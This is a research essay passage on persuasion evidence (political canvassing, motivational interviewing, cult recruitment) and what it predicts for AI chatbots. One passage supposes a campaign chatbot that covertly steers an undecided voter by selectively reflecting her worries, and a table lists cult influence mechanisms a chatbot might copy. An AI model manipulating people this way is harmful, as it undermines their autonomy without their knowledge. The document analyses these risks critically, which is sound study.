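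Social pressure helps to explain why asking people to vote works better than asking them to change sides. Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers point out in *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded* (2016) that almost everyone approves of voting, so a canvasser who encourages it has a social norm on their side. People don't agree in the same way about which candidate to support, and many Americans consider that a private matter. Whether someone voted is also on the public record. In a 2008 experiment, Gerber, Green and Christopher Larimer mailed people letters reminding them of this and got sizeable effects, although mail had usually done little. But pressure can annoy people, and Bailey and colleagues cite a study of jurors in Texas in which it could backfire.

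Turnout work usually gains more votes as well, even though persuading someone to switch is worth two votes, one gained and one taken from the opponent. With an effect of 0.58 points, 100 persuasive conversations improve the margin by a little over one vote. Working America's turnout visits in North Carolina would add nearly two votes per 100 if everyone they mobilised supported its candidate. Turnout gains also vary with the election, and Mann and Haenschen warn in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* that researchers often test turnout methods in low-profile elections, so the results may not carry over to a presidential race.

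### A campaign that worked and one that backfired

The best evidence against the minimal view comes from the French presidential election of 2012. François Hollande's Socialist campaign sent about 80,000 volunteers to knock on five million doors. Vincent Pons, the economist who ran the experiment, told the American Economic Association that conversations generally lasted three to five minutes. In *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?* (2018), Pons compared official vote counts in precincts randomly assigned to receive visits with counts in precincts that were not, so the result doesn't depend on who answers a survey.

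The visits raised Hollande's share of the vote by 3.2 percentage points in the first round and 2.8 in the second, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*. They did not affect turnout, the reverse of the usual American pattern. The gains came mostly from candidates on the right, which Pons attributes to undecided voters forming a better opinion of Hollande.

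These figures come from 791 of the campaign's 3,260 territories, because canvassers elsewhere didn't follow the random assignment. The effect across all the territories was not significant. The comparison within the 791 is still fair if local organisers didn't decide whether to cooperate after seeing which precincts they had drawn. But organisers who follow a list carefully may also train their canvassers well, so the average French campaign team might have achieved less.

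J-PAL describes the effect as largely persistent, which seems to overstate it. In the parliamentary elections a month later, the gain was 0.9 points in the first round and 0.7 in the second, a little over a quarter of the presidential figures. In the 2014 European elections, it was 0.4 points. The later elections had different candidates, so some of the fall may reflect loyalty to Hollande that did not extend to his party.

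French voters may have been easier to persuade. Door-to-door canvassing was rare there, and broadcasters had to give candidates equal coverage. In *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice*, Le Pennec and Pons (2019) used surveys from 62 elections in ten countries and found that between 17% and 29% of voters make up their minds in the last two months. The share who change their minds in that period is much smaller in the United States than in the other democracies studied, according to an Oxford University Press summary, *Study finds political campaigns may change the choices of voters* (2023). A near-zero effect in America may therefore be a poor guide to countries where more voters are undecided.

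Bailey and colleagues found that visits meant to win support for Obama reduced it. In October 2008, a liberal organisation randomly assigned 56,000 Wisconsin voters to different combinations of pro-Obama visits, calls and mail, or to no contact. The canvassers' message was ten sentences long and mostly about the economy. Being assigned a visit lowered support for Obama by about 1.9 points overall, and by 3.7 points among people who had voted in no more than two of the previous nine elections.

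The visits also changed who answered the follow-up survey. People who had never voted before were 3.9 points less likely to respond if they had been assigned a visit. Among survey respondents, canvassing appeared to raise turnout by 1.5 points, but official records for all 56,000 voters showed no significant effect. Bailey and colleagues therefore estimated how the people who didn't respond would have answered. The drop in support for Obama was statistically significant under some estimation methods but not others.

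The size of the backlash is hard to believe. Canvassers reached about 20% of the people on their list, so if the whole effect came from conversations, those conversations lowered support for Obama by more than nine points among the people reached. Leaflets left at unanswered doors might explain some of the drop, but chance probably exaggerated the estimate. The experiment is better evidence that the visits didn't help than that they did serious harm.

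### Why deep canvassing could still work

These results are compatible with the deep canvassing results, partly because deep canvassers mostly tried to change prejudice and policy views, not votes. A voter can become friendlier towards immigrants and still vote for the same party. The nearest equivalent in campaign research is persuasion on ballot measures, where ordinary contact also has an effect.

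The conversations differ in length and content too. A campaign script resembles the shorter immigration conversation, which left out the stories and also had no clear effect. Length can't be the whole explanation, since short conversations changed votes in France and a longer one about abortion had no effect in Los Angeles.

Timing matters because many of the deep canvassing studies took place outside the final weeks of a campaign over the policy in question. The immigration study is hard to explain if most contact persuades almost no one, because its effects lasted while politicians were arguing loudly about immigrants. But people don't have to match such views to a party label on a ballot.

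Differences in who was canvassed help explain the Wisconsin results, but not Working America's. Working America's experiments and the deep canvassing studies both covered only people who had answered a baseline survey. The Wisconsin canvassers worked from a list of voters who had not agreed to take part in anything, including many infrequent voters, who reacted worst. Researchers who recruit through surveys probably miss many such people, and may therefore underestimate the irritation that a real campaign causes.

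### What the view predicts for chatbots in elections

If this view is right, a chatbot that argues for a candidate in the last two months of an American general election should raise support for that candidate by well under one percentage point among the people it talks to, and almost certainly by less than two. This prediction applies to support measured on or near election day and compared with a placebo conversation. Several experiments finding gains of four or five points under those conditions would refute it. A gain of that size in a survey months before the election wouldn't, because ordinary campaign phone calls have achieved the same.

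A chatbot should do better in a primary, on a ballot measure or in a nonpartisan local race, where an effect of about three points would fit the evidence from ballot measures. It should also do better in countries where more people decide late. Campaigners might gain more by using it to remind supporters to vote, but the New Haven results cast doubt on this. If visits work because a person made the effort to come, a chatbot will raise turnout less than a canvasser giving the same information.

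This view is least reassuring about targeting. Working America needed large, expensive experiments to find the voters who responded to its message. A campaign with a chatbot could try many messages on many people at little cost, then focus on the people whose opinions changed, if it could measure their opinions afterwards. It could also return to the same voter every week. The 49 experiments measured the effect of one more contact on a person's vote, so they offer little guidance on the effect of twenty conversations with a chatbot that remembers the earlier ones.

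## Motivational interviewing: the case that people persuade themselves

Both kinds of canvasser arrive with a case to make, though deep canvassers listen to the voter first. Counsellors who use motivational interviewing try to get the client to make the case instead. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, the psychologists who developed the method, first applied it to drinking and drug use, where clients have often heard the reasons to stop many times. *Sustained impact of motivational interviewing on reducing vaccine hesitancy among postpartum mothers* (Ramalli, Cogordan and colleagues, 2026) quotes their definition of it as "a directive, client-centered counselling style" that helps people work through ambivalence.

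People facing an important decision usually have reasons on both sides. When they lean towards one option, the other starts to look better, according to *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, which describes motivational interviewing for counsellors who work by text chat. So a counsellor who tells a smoker to quit takes one side of an argument the smoker was already having with herself, and the smoker then hears herself defend smoking.

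According to *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, the central hypothesis of motivational interviewing is that people are more likely to be persuaded by what they hear themselves say. If this is right, a strong argument can backfire by making the listener rehearse a reply.

Motivational interviewing is "directive" in that the interviewer listens for particular things and acts on them. This differs from simply listening well, which added nothing to the effect of a canvasser's story in the video experiment on immigration.

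### How a counsellor steers without arguing

*A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques* (Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues, 2018) lists five core skills: asking open questions, affirming, listening reflectively, summarising, and giving information or advice only with the client's permission.

Suppose a doctor sends Marta, a smoker, to a counsellor. The counsellor begins by asking what she makes of her smoking these days, which is an open question because she can't answer it with "yes" or "no". Marta says a cigarette is the only proper break she gets at work, which is sustain talk. She adds that she hates being out of breath at the top of the stairs, which is change talk. The counsellor could repeat either remark and chooses the second, saying that the stairs have started to bother her. Marta agrees and offers more change talk, saying her daughter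 has noticed too. But then she says she probably can't quit, because she tried two years ago and lasted four days. This is sustain talk again, now about her ability to quit.

The counsellor doesn't dispute this, but affirms Marta's effort by saying that four days took some determination, then asks what got her through them. Marta remembers that she had thrown out her ashtrays and stayed away from the smokers at work. In the summary, the counsellor mentions the work breaks briefly and the stairs, the daughter and the four days at more length, then asks what she would like to do next. If Marta says she'll ring the clinic on Monday, she has made a commitment, and she has supplied all the reasons to quit herself.

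Researchers can count change talk and sustain talk in a transcript. The coding system in *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* sorts both into statements of desire, ability, reasons, need, readiness and commitment, and scores the strength of each statement from +5 to -5.

The type of question a counsellor asks strongly affects how the patient replies. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* analysed 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia. After a question about not taking the medication, 58% of the patients' replies were sustain talk and 8% were change talk. After a question that covered both sides, 19% were sustain talk and 36% were change talk. This isn't very surprising, since people tend to answer what they are asked. The researchers were surprised, however,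 that patients followed affirmations with a neutral remark nine times out of ten.

### Results for drinking, drugs and smoking

*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing* (Lundahl, Kunz and colleagues, 2010) combined 119 studies in which human counsellors used the method on problems ranging from drinking and gambling to diet. It included only studies that isolated the effect of the interviewing or compared it with another treatment. The average effect was 0.22 standard deviations. The effect was 0.28 against weak comparisons, such as a waiting list or a leaflet, and 0.09 against other specific treatments, a result that chance could explain.

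The same pattern appears in *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol*, a 2023 review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane. It covers 93 randomised studies of alcohol and drug use with 22,776 participants. The table gives effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers favour motivational interviewing, and an asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

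| Comparison group | Straight after treatment | Short-term follow-up | Medium-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.48* | 0.20* | 0.12* | 0.12 |
| Usual treatment | -0.14* | 0.07 | 0.12* | 0.06 |
| Assessment and feedback | not measured | 0.09 | 0.24* | 0.24* |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The bottom row fits poorly with the view that people persuade themselves. Cochrane gives an educational programme about drugs and alcohol as a typical example of the other active treatments. In such a programme, somebody else supplies the reasons, yet clients did about as well as with motivational interviewing. One reply is that motivational interviewing takes less time. Lundahl and colleagues describe seven earlier trials against active treatments in which the difference in results was close to zero, but the other treatments took three hours longer on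 average. That is a good reason for a clinic to use motivational interviewing, but it doesn't show that the method works through self-persuasion.

How fast the effects fade is less certain. The apparent steep drop in the top row doesn't come from following one group of people over time. The row's first figure, 0.48, comes from six studies with 471 participants, and its interval runs from 0.07 to 0.89, so the true effect may never have been that high. Hettema, Steele and Miller's *Motivational interviewing* (2005) found a similar fall across 72 trials, from 0.77 at first to 0.30 at follow-ups of up to a year. Lundahl and colleagues warn that one extreme study, with an effect of 3.40, may have inflated that review's overall average. In the comparison with assessment and feedback, however, the advantage was larger at the later follow-ups. A trial in Spanish primary care, *Effectiveness of a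 Motivational Interviewing-Based Intervention in Decreasing Risky Alcohol Use*, also found that patients who received the intervention drank less than those who got the usual health advice, especially after six and twelve months. A slow decline from a small starting effect fits most of these results, but none of them gives a reliable estimate of how much of the effect lasts.

The studies are often weak. Cochrane's reviewers judged 69 of the 93 to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect, and their confidence in the results ranged from moderate to none.

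The evidence for smoking is even weaker. Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people to quit smoking?* (2019) covers 37 trials with over 15,000 smokers, followed for at least six months. Smokers who had motivational interviewing were 0.84 times as likely to quit as those who had no treatment (confidence interval 0.63 to 1.12), and 1.24 times as likely as those who had other kinds of support (0.91 to 1.69). Neither result rules out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

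In that review, more intensive interviewing, usually meaning more or longer sessions, seemed to raise quit rates by 23% over the less intensive kind. The difference vanished when the reviewers removed the three studies at risk of bias, but the estimate from the remaining two was very imprecise. We therefore can't assume that a chatbot will persuade more people just because it can keep asking questions for as long as they like.

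### Twenty minutes after a birth

Vaccination is closer to political persuasion than addiction is, because parents' doubts are partly about what is true. From 2010 to 2011, Gagneur and colleagues offered new mothers at a hospital in Sherbrooke, Quebec, a single session of about 20 minutes. By seven months, 74.3% of babies whose mothers had agreed to a session were fully vaccinated, compared with 68.6% of babies whose mothers had not been approached. The first group includes babies whose mothers agreed but then missed the session. The difference of 5.7 percentage points amounts to one more fully vaccinated baby for every 18 mothers who agreed. The difference was only 2.7 points at three months, and it grew as more of the families who had not been approached fell behind schedule.

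The data come from public health records, so no mother could have exaggerated to please an interviewer. But the researchers didn't assign the sessions at random. They approached mothers in the order they had given birth, during office hours, and left out those who needed acute care. The unapproached group included more caesarean births and more babies in the neonatal ward, though adjusting for these differences barely changed the result. Babies whose mothers refused the session had about the same vaccine coverage as the unapproached group, which is some reassurance that willing mothers weren't simply keener on vaccines.

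The team then ran a randomised trial with 2,695 parents in four Quebec hospitals. Gagneur, Battista and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards*, report that the share of interviewed parents who would "certainly" vaccinate rose from 78% before the session to 90% afterwards. This rise is much less informative than it sounds, because the figures come only from parents who had the interview, and they answered the second questionnaire before going home, knowing what the interviewer hoped for. The trial's protocol, *Promoting vaccination in the province of Québec*, describes a plan to compare the children's vaccination records at age three between the two randomised groups, which would be a far better test.

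Ramalli and colleagues compared randomised groups at two maternity wards in southern France. Midwives gave 733 mothers either a motivational interview of 10 to 30 minutes or a leaflet. Seven months later, vaccine hesitancy on a scale from 0 to 100 had fallen by 8.4 points in the interview group and by 4.1 in the leaflet group. The headline figure, a 10.1-point advantage for the interview, comes from a statistical model that corrects for who answered the follow-up, which only 407 of the mothers did. The unadjusted difference of 4.3 points is safer to apply to other settings. The advantage immediately after the session was 5.8 points, so much of it seems to have lasted, although the two figures cover different sets of mothers. The researchers didn't measure vaccinations, which France requires by law, and detecting a difference in them would have taken a bigger trial.

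The interviewers in Quebec also explained the diseases, the vaccines and the side effects, so the sessions combined self-persuasion with a lot of information. Mothers in the comparison groups got only a leaflet or nothing extra, so twenty minutes of friendly explanation alone from a trained person might have worked as well.

*A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* comes closer to separating the two. Of the 30 Romanian family doctors who took part, some learned motivational interviewing, some learned to respond with empathy and then refute the patient's argument, and the rest had no training. They talked to 334 patients who were hesitant about a flu or human papillomavirus vaccine. Patients whose doctors refuted their arguments became more positive about vaccines and more willing to have one, but more of the patients who had motivational interviews booked an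 appointment. With so few doctors in each group, one or two unusually persuasive ones could have produced either result. If the pattern holds up, though, drawing out people's own reasons is better at getting them to act than supplying reasons is, even though it changes their views less.

### Does change talk cause the change?

In theory, the counsellor's skill produces change talk, and change talk then produces change. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) tested both steps with data from 36 studies and 3,025 participants, most of it raw data obtained from the original researchers.

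Counsellors who used more of the method's skills heard more change talk (r = 0.55), but also more sustain talk (r = 0.40). Part of both correlations may arise because longer or livelier sessions contain more of everything being counted. When Magill and colleagues used proportions instead of counts, the correlation between skilful counselling and the client's proportion of change talk fell to 0.11.

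On the second link, clients who spent a larger share of their talk arguing for change later had less of the risky behaviour, with a correlation of 0.16. That accounts for under 3% of the variation in the behaviour between clients. The amount of change talk on its own did not predict the outcome, but clients who argued more against change (sustain talk) did worse, with a correlation of 0.19. If the links formed a simple causal chain, the correlation between the counsellor's skill and the client's behaviour that runs through the client's words would be about 0.02 (0.11 × 0.16).

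Even these small correlations may not be causal. Clients who have already half decided to stop drinking will probably say so and then stop, whatever the counsellor does, and those who don't intend to stop will say so too.

Smaller studies disagree about which kind of talk matters. In 2003, Paul Amrhein and colleagues found that statements of commitment late in a session predicted which clients would be doing well a year later, a finding that did much to start research on client language. But in 54 recorded sessions with homeless adolescents, described in *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, such statements did not predict outcomes. The adolescents said they didn't want to change, or couldn't, only about once every eight minutes, but these statements strongly predicted less abstinence. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*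 reports a similar result for harmful drinkers in Goa, India, where reducing talk against change mattered more than encouraging talk in favour of it.

A better test varies what the counsellor does. Jon Morgenstern and colleagues compared four sessions of motivational interviewing with a version in which the counsellor didn't steer towards change, and with no treatment. According to *Development and differentiability of three brief interventions for risky alcohol use*, all three groups had similar outcomes. This is evidence against steering as the active ingredient, but it isn't decisive, because if the full method did no better than no treatment in that trial, there was no effect to attribute to any ingredient.

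Miller and Rollnick's warning against arguing with clients is the best-supported part of their account. People who spend a conversation defending what they already do tend to keep doing it, and a counsellor who argues may encourage them to defend it. There is much less evidence that getting people to voice reasons for changing makes them change.

### Handing the method to a machine

A chatbot seems able to do almost everything the interviewer did with Marta. It can ask open questions, pick out her remark about the stairs and write a summary, and it won't get impatient and start lecturing. Researchers in Toronto have built one for smokers, called MIBot. The human trials show what to look for in a test of such a program. Smokers who report feeling readier to quit straight after a chat, like the Quebec parents who filled in a second questionnaire before leaving hospital, are answering before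 they have had a chance to act. Comparing the chatbot with no treatment would show whether it helps, but finding out whether drawing out the smoker's own reasons is what helps would require comparing it with a chatbot that spends as long giving advice.

The view predicts that a chatbot that asks people what they see in the other side's political position, and builds on their answers, should change more minds than one that supplies arguments, and that the advantage should be larger weeks later. The counselling trials suggest a more modest result, with the asking chatbot beating a neutral chat by perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations and doing about as well as the arguing one. If the arguing chatbot is clearly more persuasive, people's political opinions don't work the way the theory says. The asking approach should also fail with people who feel no ambivalence, because they have no doubts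 to draw out. Participants who type more objections during the chat should move less, which researchers can check in the transcripts.

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on part of the case that people persuade themselves. It recruited 527 American Democrats and Republicans, most of whom debated or discussed an issue such as postal voting with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for about 16 minutes. Some argued for their own view while the chatbot supplied the opposing arguments. Others had to come up with the opposing arguments themselves while the chatbot defended their view. A small reference group wrote essays alone.

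People who read the chatbot's opposing arguments moved further towards the other side than people who produced such arguments themselves, by 0.20 standard deviations. Older research on self-persuasion had suggested that producing the arguments would change opinions more. The readers also softened more towards people who disagreed with them, by 0.21 standard deviations.

The result in favour of self-generated arguments came later and on a different measure, a questionnaire about how readily people take others' perspectives. In the two weeks after the first session, the scores of people who had argued against themselves rose slightly, by 0.17 standard deviations of the change scores. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's defence of people's real opinions held back any change at first, and that people later forgot the chatbot's arguments sooner than their own.

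This is weak evidence that self-generated arguments last longer. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance, and a third of participants didn't return for the second session. The comparison included only ten essay writers. Over the whole study, neither group's perspective-taking changed significantly. The second session covered a new issue, so the experiment doesn't show how long any change of opinion lasted.

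The experiment also wasn't much like motivational interviewing. Miller and Rollnick's counsellor avoids defending the status quo, but this chatbot spent a quarter of an hour fluently defending participants' existing views while they tried to argue against them. Afterwards, they felt less understanding of the other side than people who had written the same kind of essay alone. About 17% of those told to argue against their own view never did. Marta had her own doubts about smoking, whereas these participants had to invent a case that many of them found unconvincing. The experiment suggests that making people produce arguments isn't enough. A chatbot that asked about doubts they already had might do better.

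### When the persuader picks the goal

Marta went to see someone about her smoking, and whether she quits is up to her. *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing* describes promoting patients' autonomy as important to motivational interviewing, and the rule about asking permission before giving advice also promotes their autonomy.

Even in medicine, the client doesn't always choose the goal. The mothers in Quebec hadn't come to hospital for help with doubts about vaccines. But they agreed to a session they knew was about immunisation, and the interviewers aimed to protect their children, so most people would probably see little wrong with it. *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* considers the harder question of whether it is acceptable to use the method to encourage dying patients to tell their families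 about their prognosis. A patient may have good reasons for keeping quiet, and an interviewer who has already decided that the patient should tell them will be listening for reasons to do so.

A campaign could use the same technique on an undecided voter. Its chatbot would ask what worries her about the rival candidate, reflect those worries back in slightly sharper words, and ignore her doubts about its own candidate. The rival's chatbot could do the reverse with her. Neither would need to make a factual claim, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. She might well believe after either conversation that she had made up her own mind.

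Each reason is the voter's own, unlike the reasons in a television advertisement, but the chatbot selects which ones get the most attention. Marta's counsellor also gave less space to her work breaks than to the stairs. That was acceptable because Marta knew what the session was for and could have said that she didn't want to quit. If the voter doesn't know whom the chatbot works for, she has no reason to ask what it left out. This could be process harm, under the distinction that Akbulut and colleagues draw, even if she votes as she would have anyway.

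To limit demand effects, Zhu and colleagues told participants that the study was collecting opinions to train AI, and explained its real purpose in a message afterwards. A campaign does not have to give voters a similar explanation unless someone requires it.

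## Cult recruitment: the case that friendship comes before belief

Canvassers and counsellors usually have one conversation, or a few, to change someone's mind. Religious movements can spend months on a single convert, and they ask for much more than a vote or a vaccination. Some converts gave up promising careers, or left a husband and children, for a doctrine they had doubted at first. Sociologists who watched people join such movements came to think that most converts grew attached to the members before they accepted the beliefs.

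Newspapers usually call these movements cults. Barker (1986), in the research review *Religious Movements*, calls the word highly derogatory and warns that it lumps together groups with little in common. Most of the evidence here comes from two very different groups, the Mormons and the Unification Church, whose members became known as Moonies.

### What researchers can learn without an experiment

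Sociologists studied cult recruitment by living alongside the groups, interviewing members, and counting who joined and who left, because they could not randomly assign people to be befriended by cult members. If most converts had a friend in the group, the friendship may have led them to join, but loneliness could also have led them both to make the friend and to join.

Observation can still settle some questions without a control group. A researcher who is there from the start can see whether the friendship or the belief came first, and counting the people who resisted a recruiting technique can test the claim that it is irresistible. But that count can't show how many of those who joined would have joined a similar group anyway.

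Barker's main complaint in 1986 was that few studies compared converts with people who hadn't converted. One team had found nine reasons why young adults join cults, including a search for family, adolescent rebellion, idealism and dead-end jobs. Barker remarked that reasons this broad don't explain why other young adults don't join.

### Seven conditions for a conversion

For *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), Lofland and Stark followed a small group on the American West Coast from early 1962. Its members believed that a Korean messiah would restore the world to the conditions of the Garden of Eden by 1967. The paper uses false names, but the group was the beginning of the Unification Church in America. It had 21 converts by mid-1963, and the researchers had complete information on 15 of them.

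They proposed seven conditions, each of which leaves fewer people available to recruit:

1. The person has felt for a long time that life falls painfully short of what they wanted. Elmer, a factory worker, thought of himself as an inventor and a man of learning, but had failed at college twice.
2. They look to religion to explain their problems. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and a psychiatric ward, and never decided which explanation to accept.
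3. Ordinary churches have disappointed them, so they are searching for something else.
4. They meet the group at a turning point, such as a move to a new town, a business failure or the end of a degree.
5. They form an affective bond with at least one member, or already have one.
6. They have no close ties outside the group, or those ties don't hold them back.
7. They spend time with committed members every day, usually by moving in with them.

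The first six conditions produced someone who sincerely professed the faith. It took the seventh to produce someone who would work for it.

Lofland and Stark argued that attachment came before belief, and concluded that conversion was "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". They had seen people become attached while still doubting the doctrine. Lester, a graduate student, had turned his life over to the group's leader, Miss Lee, and weeks later was still trying to reconcile her teaching with his intellect. Miss Lee recalled her own conversion in Korea similarly. She couldn't agree with the message intellectually, but she enjoyed the messiah's company and lived in his house until she decided that the message was true.

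Ties to people outside the group worked against conversion. A newly married student grew close to Lester and Miss Lee and began to adopt their beliefs, but the meetings embarrassed his wife. One night he rushed in and announced in tears that he was leaving, although he still thought the message was probably true. He didn't lose the belief completely until months later. This is only one case, but it's revealing because his beliefs conflicted with his strongest attachment and he followed the attachment.

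Fifteen converts are far too few to show that all seven conditions are necessary and together sufficient. Several of the conditions are also easy to meet. Many young adults have a frustrated ambition and have recently moved or finished a course, and Lofland and Stark acknowledge that many people have worse problems than the converts had. To show that the conditions are sufficient, Lofland and Stark would have needed to find everyone who met all seven and check that each of them joined. According to Breschel, Lofland later said that the model was an example of how to study one movement and was not meant for wider use.

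Converts' memories are another problem. McKinnon points out that people constantly revise their life stories and that conversion makes the revision more drastic. Someone who believes they have just found the truth has a reason to remember the years before it as miserable, so the evidence for the first condition is weak. The evidence about friendship is better because the researchers saw some of the friendships form. Stark recalls in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History* that converts came to stress the doctrine when they explained why they had joined, though he and Lofland had watched the attachment come first.

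### Missionaries at the door and in a friend's home

The Mormon church keeps unusually good records. In 1980, Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge published the results of its missionary work in Washington State in 1976 and 1977. The sociologist Sean Everton summarises them in *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* (2013).

| How the missionaries met the person | Share of contacts that led to a conversion |
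|---|---|
| Door to door | 0.1% |
| A Mormon suggested the person, but the missionaries didn't say who | 7% |
| A Mormon suggested the person, and the missionaries said who | 8% |
| In the home of a Mormon friend or relative | About 50% |

A meeting in a friend's home was about 500 times as likely to end in a conversion as a knock on a stranger's door. Friendship can't account for all of that difference, because missionaries often come in after friends or relatives have already brought someone to a serious level of interest (Stark 1998, *The Basis of Mormon Success*). Suppose a Mormon has 20 close friends outside the church and invites only the two who keep asking about it. If one of them converts, the missionaries' success rate is 50%, even though only 5% of the friends have joined.

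The two middle rows show that missionaries who kept the friend's name to themselves did almost as well as those who mentioned it. They also did about 70 times as well as missionaries who knocked on doors at random. Mentioning a mutual friend seems to add little, so the large gap between referrals and random visits must come mostly from whom Mormons choose to suggest, or from what the friend had said and done before the missionaries arrived. We can't separate these explanations using the figures, and the second would still be an effect of friendship.

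The Mormon church itself seems to have believed that friendship helps recruitment. Stark and Bainbridge found detailed recruiting instructions in its official magazine. Members were to build close personal ties with people outside the church, play down or avoid religion while doing so, and mention only later that they were Mormons.

In 1980, David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson reviewed studies of a wider range of movements, from Catholic Pentecostals to the March of Dimes, a health charity. According to Everton, every group but one had recruited more than half of its members through relatives and friends, and several had recruited over 90% that way. The exception was the Hare Krishna movement, which required members to cut their ties with outsiders, so they had to recruit strangers in public places.

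Even if 90% of members had a friend in the group before they joined, having such a friend may not make joining likely. Most people with a Mormon friend never become Mormons. We'd also need to know how common these friendships are among people who didn't join. Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, a campaign that recruited students to register Black voters, comes closer to an answer because it covered both students who went and students who didn't. The main difference between them was whether they had a tie to someone who was going or was otherwise involved in the civil rights movement.

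Stark argues that movements that recruit by befriending lonely people grow slowly, because a convert with no friends can't introduce the group to anyone else. Members must then keep making new friends outside the group, even though a growing share of the membership finds that hard.

### Who stayed after the workshop

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential Unification Church workshop in the London area during 1979. Unlike studies of converts, hers included people who never joined. She reports in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (2011) that 90% of them didn't join and that most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book *The Making of a Moonie*, reported that 4% of the group were full-time members two years later.

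Out of every 1,000 guests, about 100 joined and 40 stayed. Marc Galanter followed 104 potential converts in the United States at around the same time, and Barker describes the results as remarkably similar. The high turnover helps explain why the movement looked bigger than it was. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, indignant listeners called to say they knew of hundreds who had joined. Barker and the callers could both have been right, because so many people had joined and left.

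The church's opponents interpret the same figures differently. Only about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's evangelical rallies answered his call to come forward, and those who did then went home to their families and jobs. Turning 4% of weekend guests into full-time missionaries is impressive by comparison. The comparison is not quite fair, because people who agree to a residential workshop are already more interested than the average person in a stadium, but 4% is still a high rate for such a large change in how people live.

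Barker's opponents also accused her of being too close to the movement. She first met its members when it invited her to a conference, and one of them later offered her access. She insisted on independent funding, and on a complete list of British members so that she could choose interviewees at random. A friendly researcher might still ask softer questions, but friendliness is less likely to bias a count of who stayed.

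### The dispute over brainwashing

During the 1970s, anti-cult groups told worried parents that cults used techniques their adult children could neither resist nor recover from. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their children and hold them until they renounced the faith. The idea that people could not resist these techniques won more sympathy after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died at Jonestown, a settlement in Guyana, most of them from cyanide.

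The psychologists and psychiatrists who supported this account generally followed Robert Jay Lifton. His 1961 book on thought reform in Communist China described places where the authorities controlled what people heard, demanded confessions and treated their doctrine as beyond question. The psychologist Margaret Singer applied similar ideas to new religions. *Report of the APA Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques* (Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1986), written for the American Psychological Association, also covered psychotherapy cults and commercial self-improvement courses. The association declined to endorse the report.

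The New York Review of Books describes Chris Edwards's account of a Unification Church camp at Boonville, California, where he felt "high from this smiling group". The only cards he could send home had clowns and puppies on them, and when he phoned his family, a member listened in. Barely six weeks after his first dinner with the group, he was working for it full-time.

Barker's figures rule out the strong version of the theory, in which the recruitment technique is irresistible and its effects irreversible, because 90% of people resist it and most converts leave within two years. Barker also criticises the theory's supporters for rarely studying current members and relying heavily on former ones, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Several studies found that deprogrammed members condemned the movements more than members who left on their own did. Their testimony is poor evidence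 of mind control because their deprogrammers had just spent days telling them that the group controlled their minds.

Each side also had a theory about why the other was wrong. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, argues that the idea of brainwashing suits nearly everyone because it clears parents, former members and society of any responsibility. Kent and Lindquist (2020), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, suggest that political and ideological values also influence how sociologists respond to such disputes. Both points are plausible, but neither is evidence of what happened to the recruits.

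Low joining rates don't refute all of Singer's case. A method that fails with nine people in ten can still exploit the tenth, and some of the tactics are well documented. Lofland and Stark report that the early group found most of its recruits by going to other people's religious gatherings and posing as fellow seekers. According to the Spectator's review, workshop guests were never left alone. Posing as a seeker does process harm, in Akbulut and colleagues' sense, even to people who never join.

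The two accounts are also closer than the argument suggests. Barker cites sociologists who questioned whether the gradual drift that Lofland and Stark describe is so different from brainwashing. Lofland and Stark quote Edgar Schein's research on coercive persuasion of prisoners, which found that the strongest influence was a prisoner's identification with a cellmate who had already changed. Even where the authorities could use force, a personal bond seems to have accounted for much of the change.

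Some sociologists who still defend the idea of brainwashing, including Benjamin Zablocki and Stephen Kent, now use it mainly to explain why people stay. But ordinary attachment can explain that too. Everton, in *Networks and Religion*, reports Stark and Bainbridge's figures from a group that expected the world to end soon. Of the members who were close relatives of its leaders, 14% left early, compared with 25% of those related to the leaders' relatives and two-thirds of those with no family in the group. Relatives of the leaders may also have been keener believers, so family ties may not explain the whole difference. Still, some members would lose their family by leaving, which gave them a reason to stay even without any special technique.

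### Five mechanisms that work together

Recruiters combined friendship with several other elements, so "friendship comes before belief" is a simplification. The table lists each of these elements separately because a chatbot might reproduce some and not others.

| Mechanism | How it could change someone | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affective bond | People trust someone they are attached to and want to agree with them | Elmer wanted to unite with Miss Lee on the day they met, before he fully understood her message |
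| Isolation from other voices | Nobody the person cares about argues back | A German immigrant told his mother about the group only months after he had accepted its beliefs |
| Group approval | Agreement brings warmth, and doubt risks losing it | Workshop guests in San Francisco received a rose for being the "beautiful person of the weekend" |
| Small steps of commitment | Each step makes the next one seem smaller | The immigrant's sister took 11 months to move in, and soon afterwards became a missionary |
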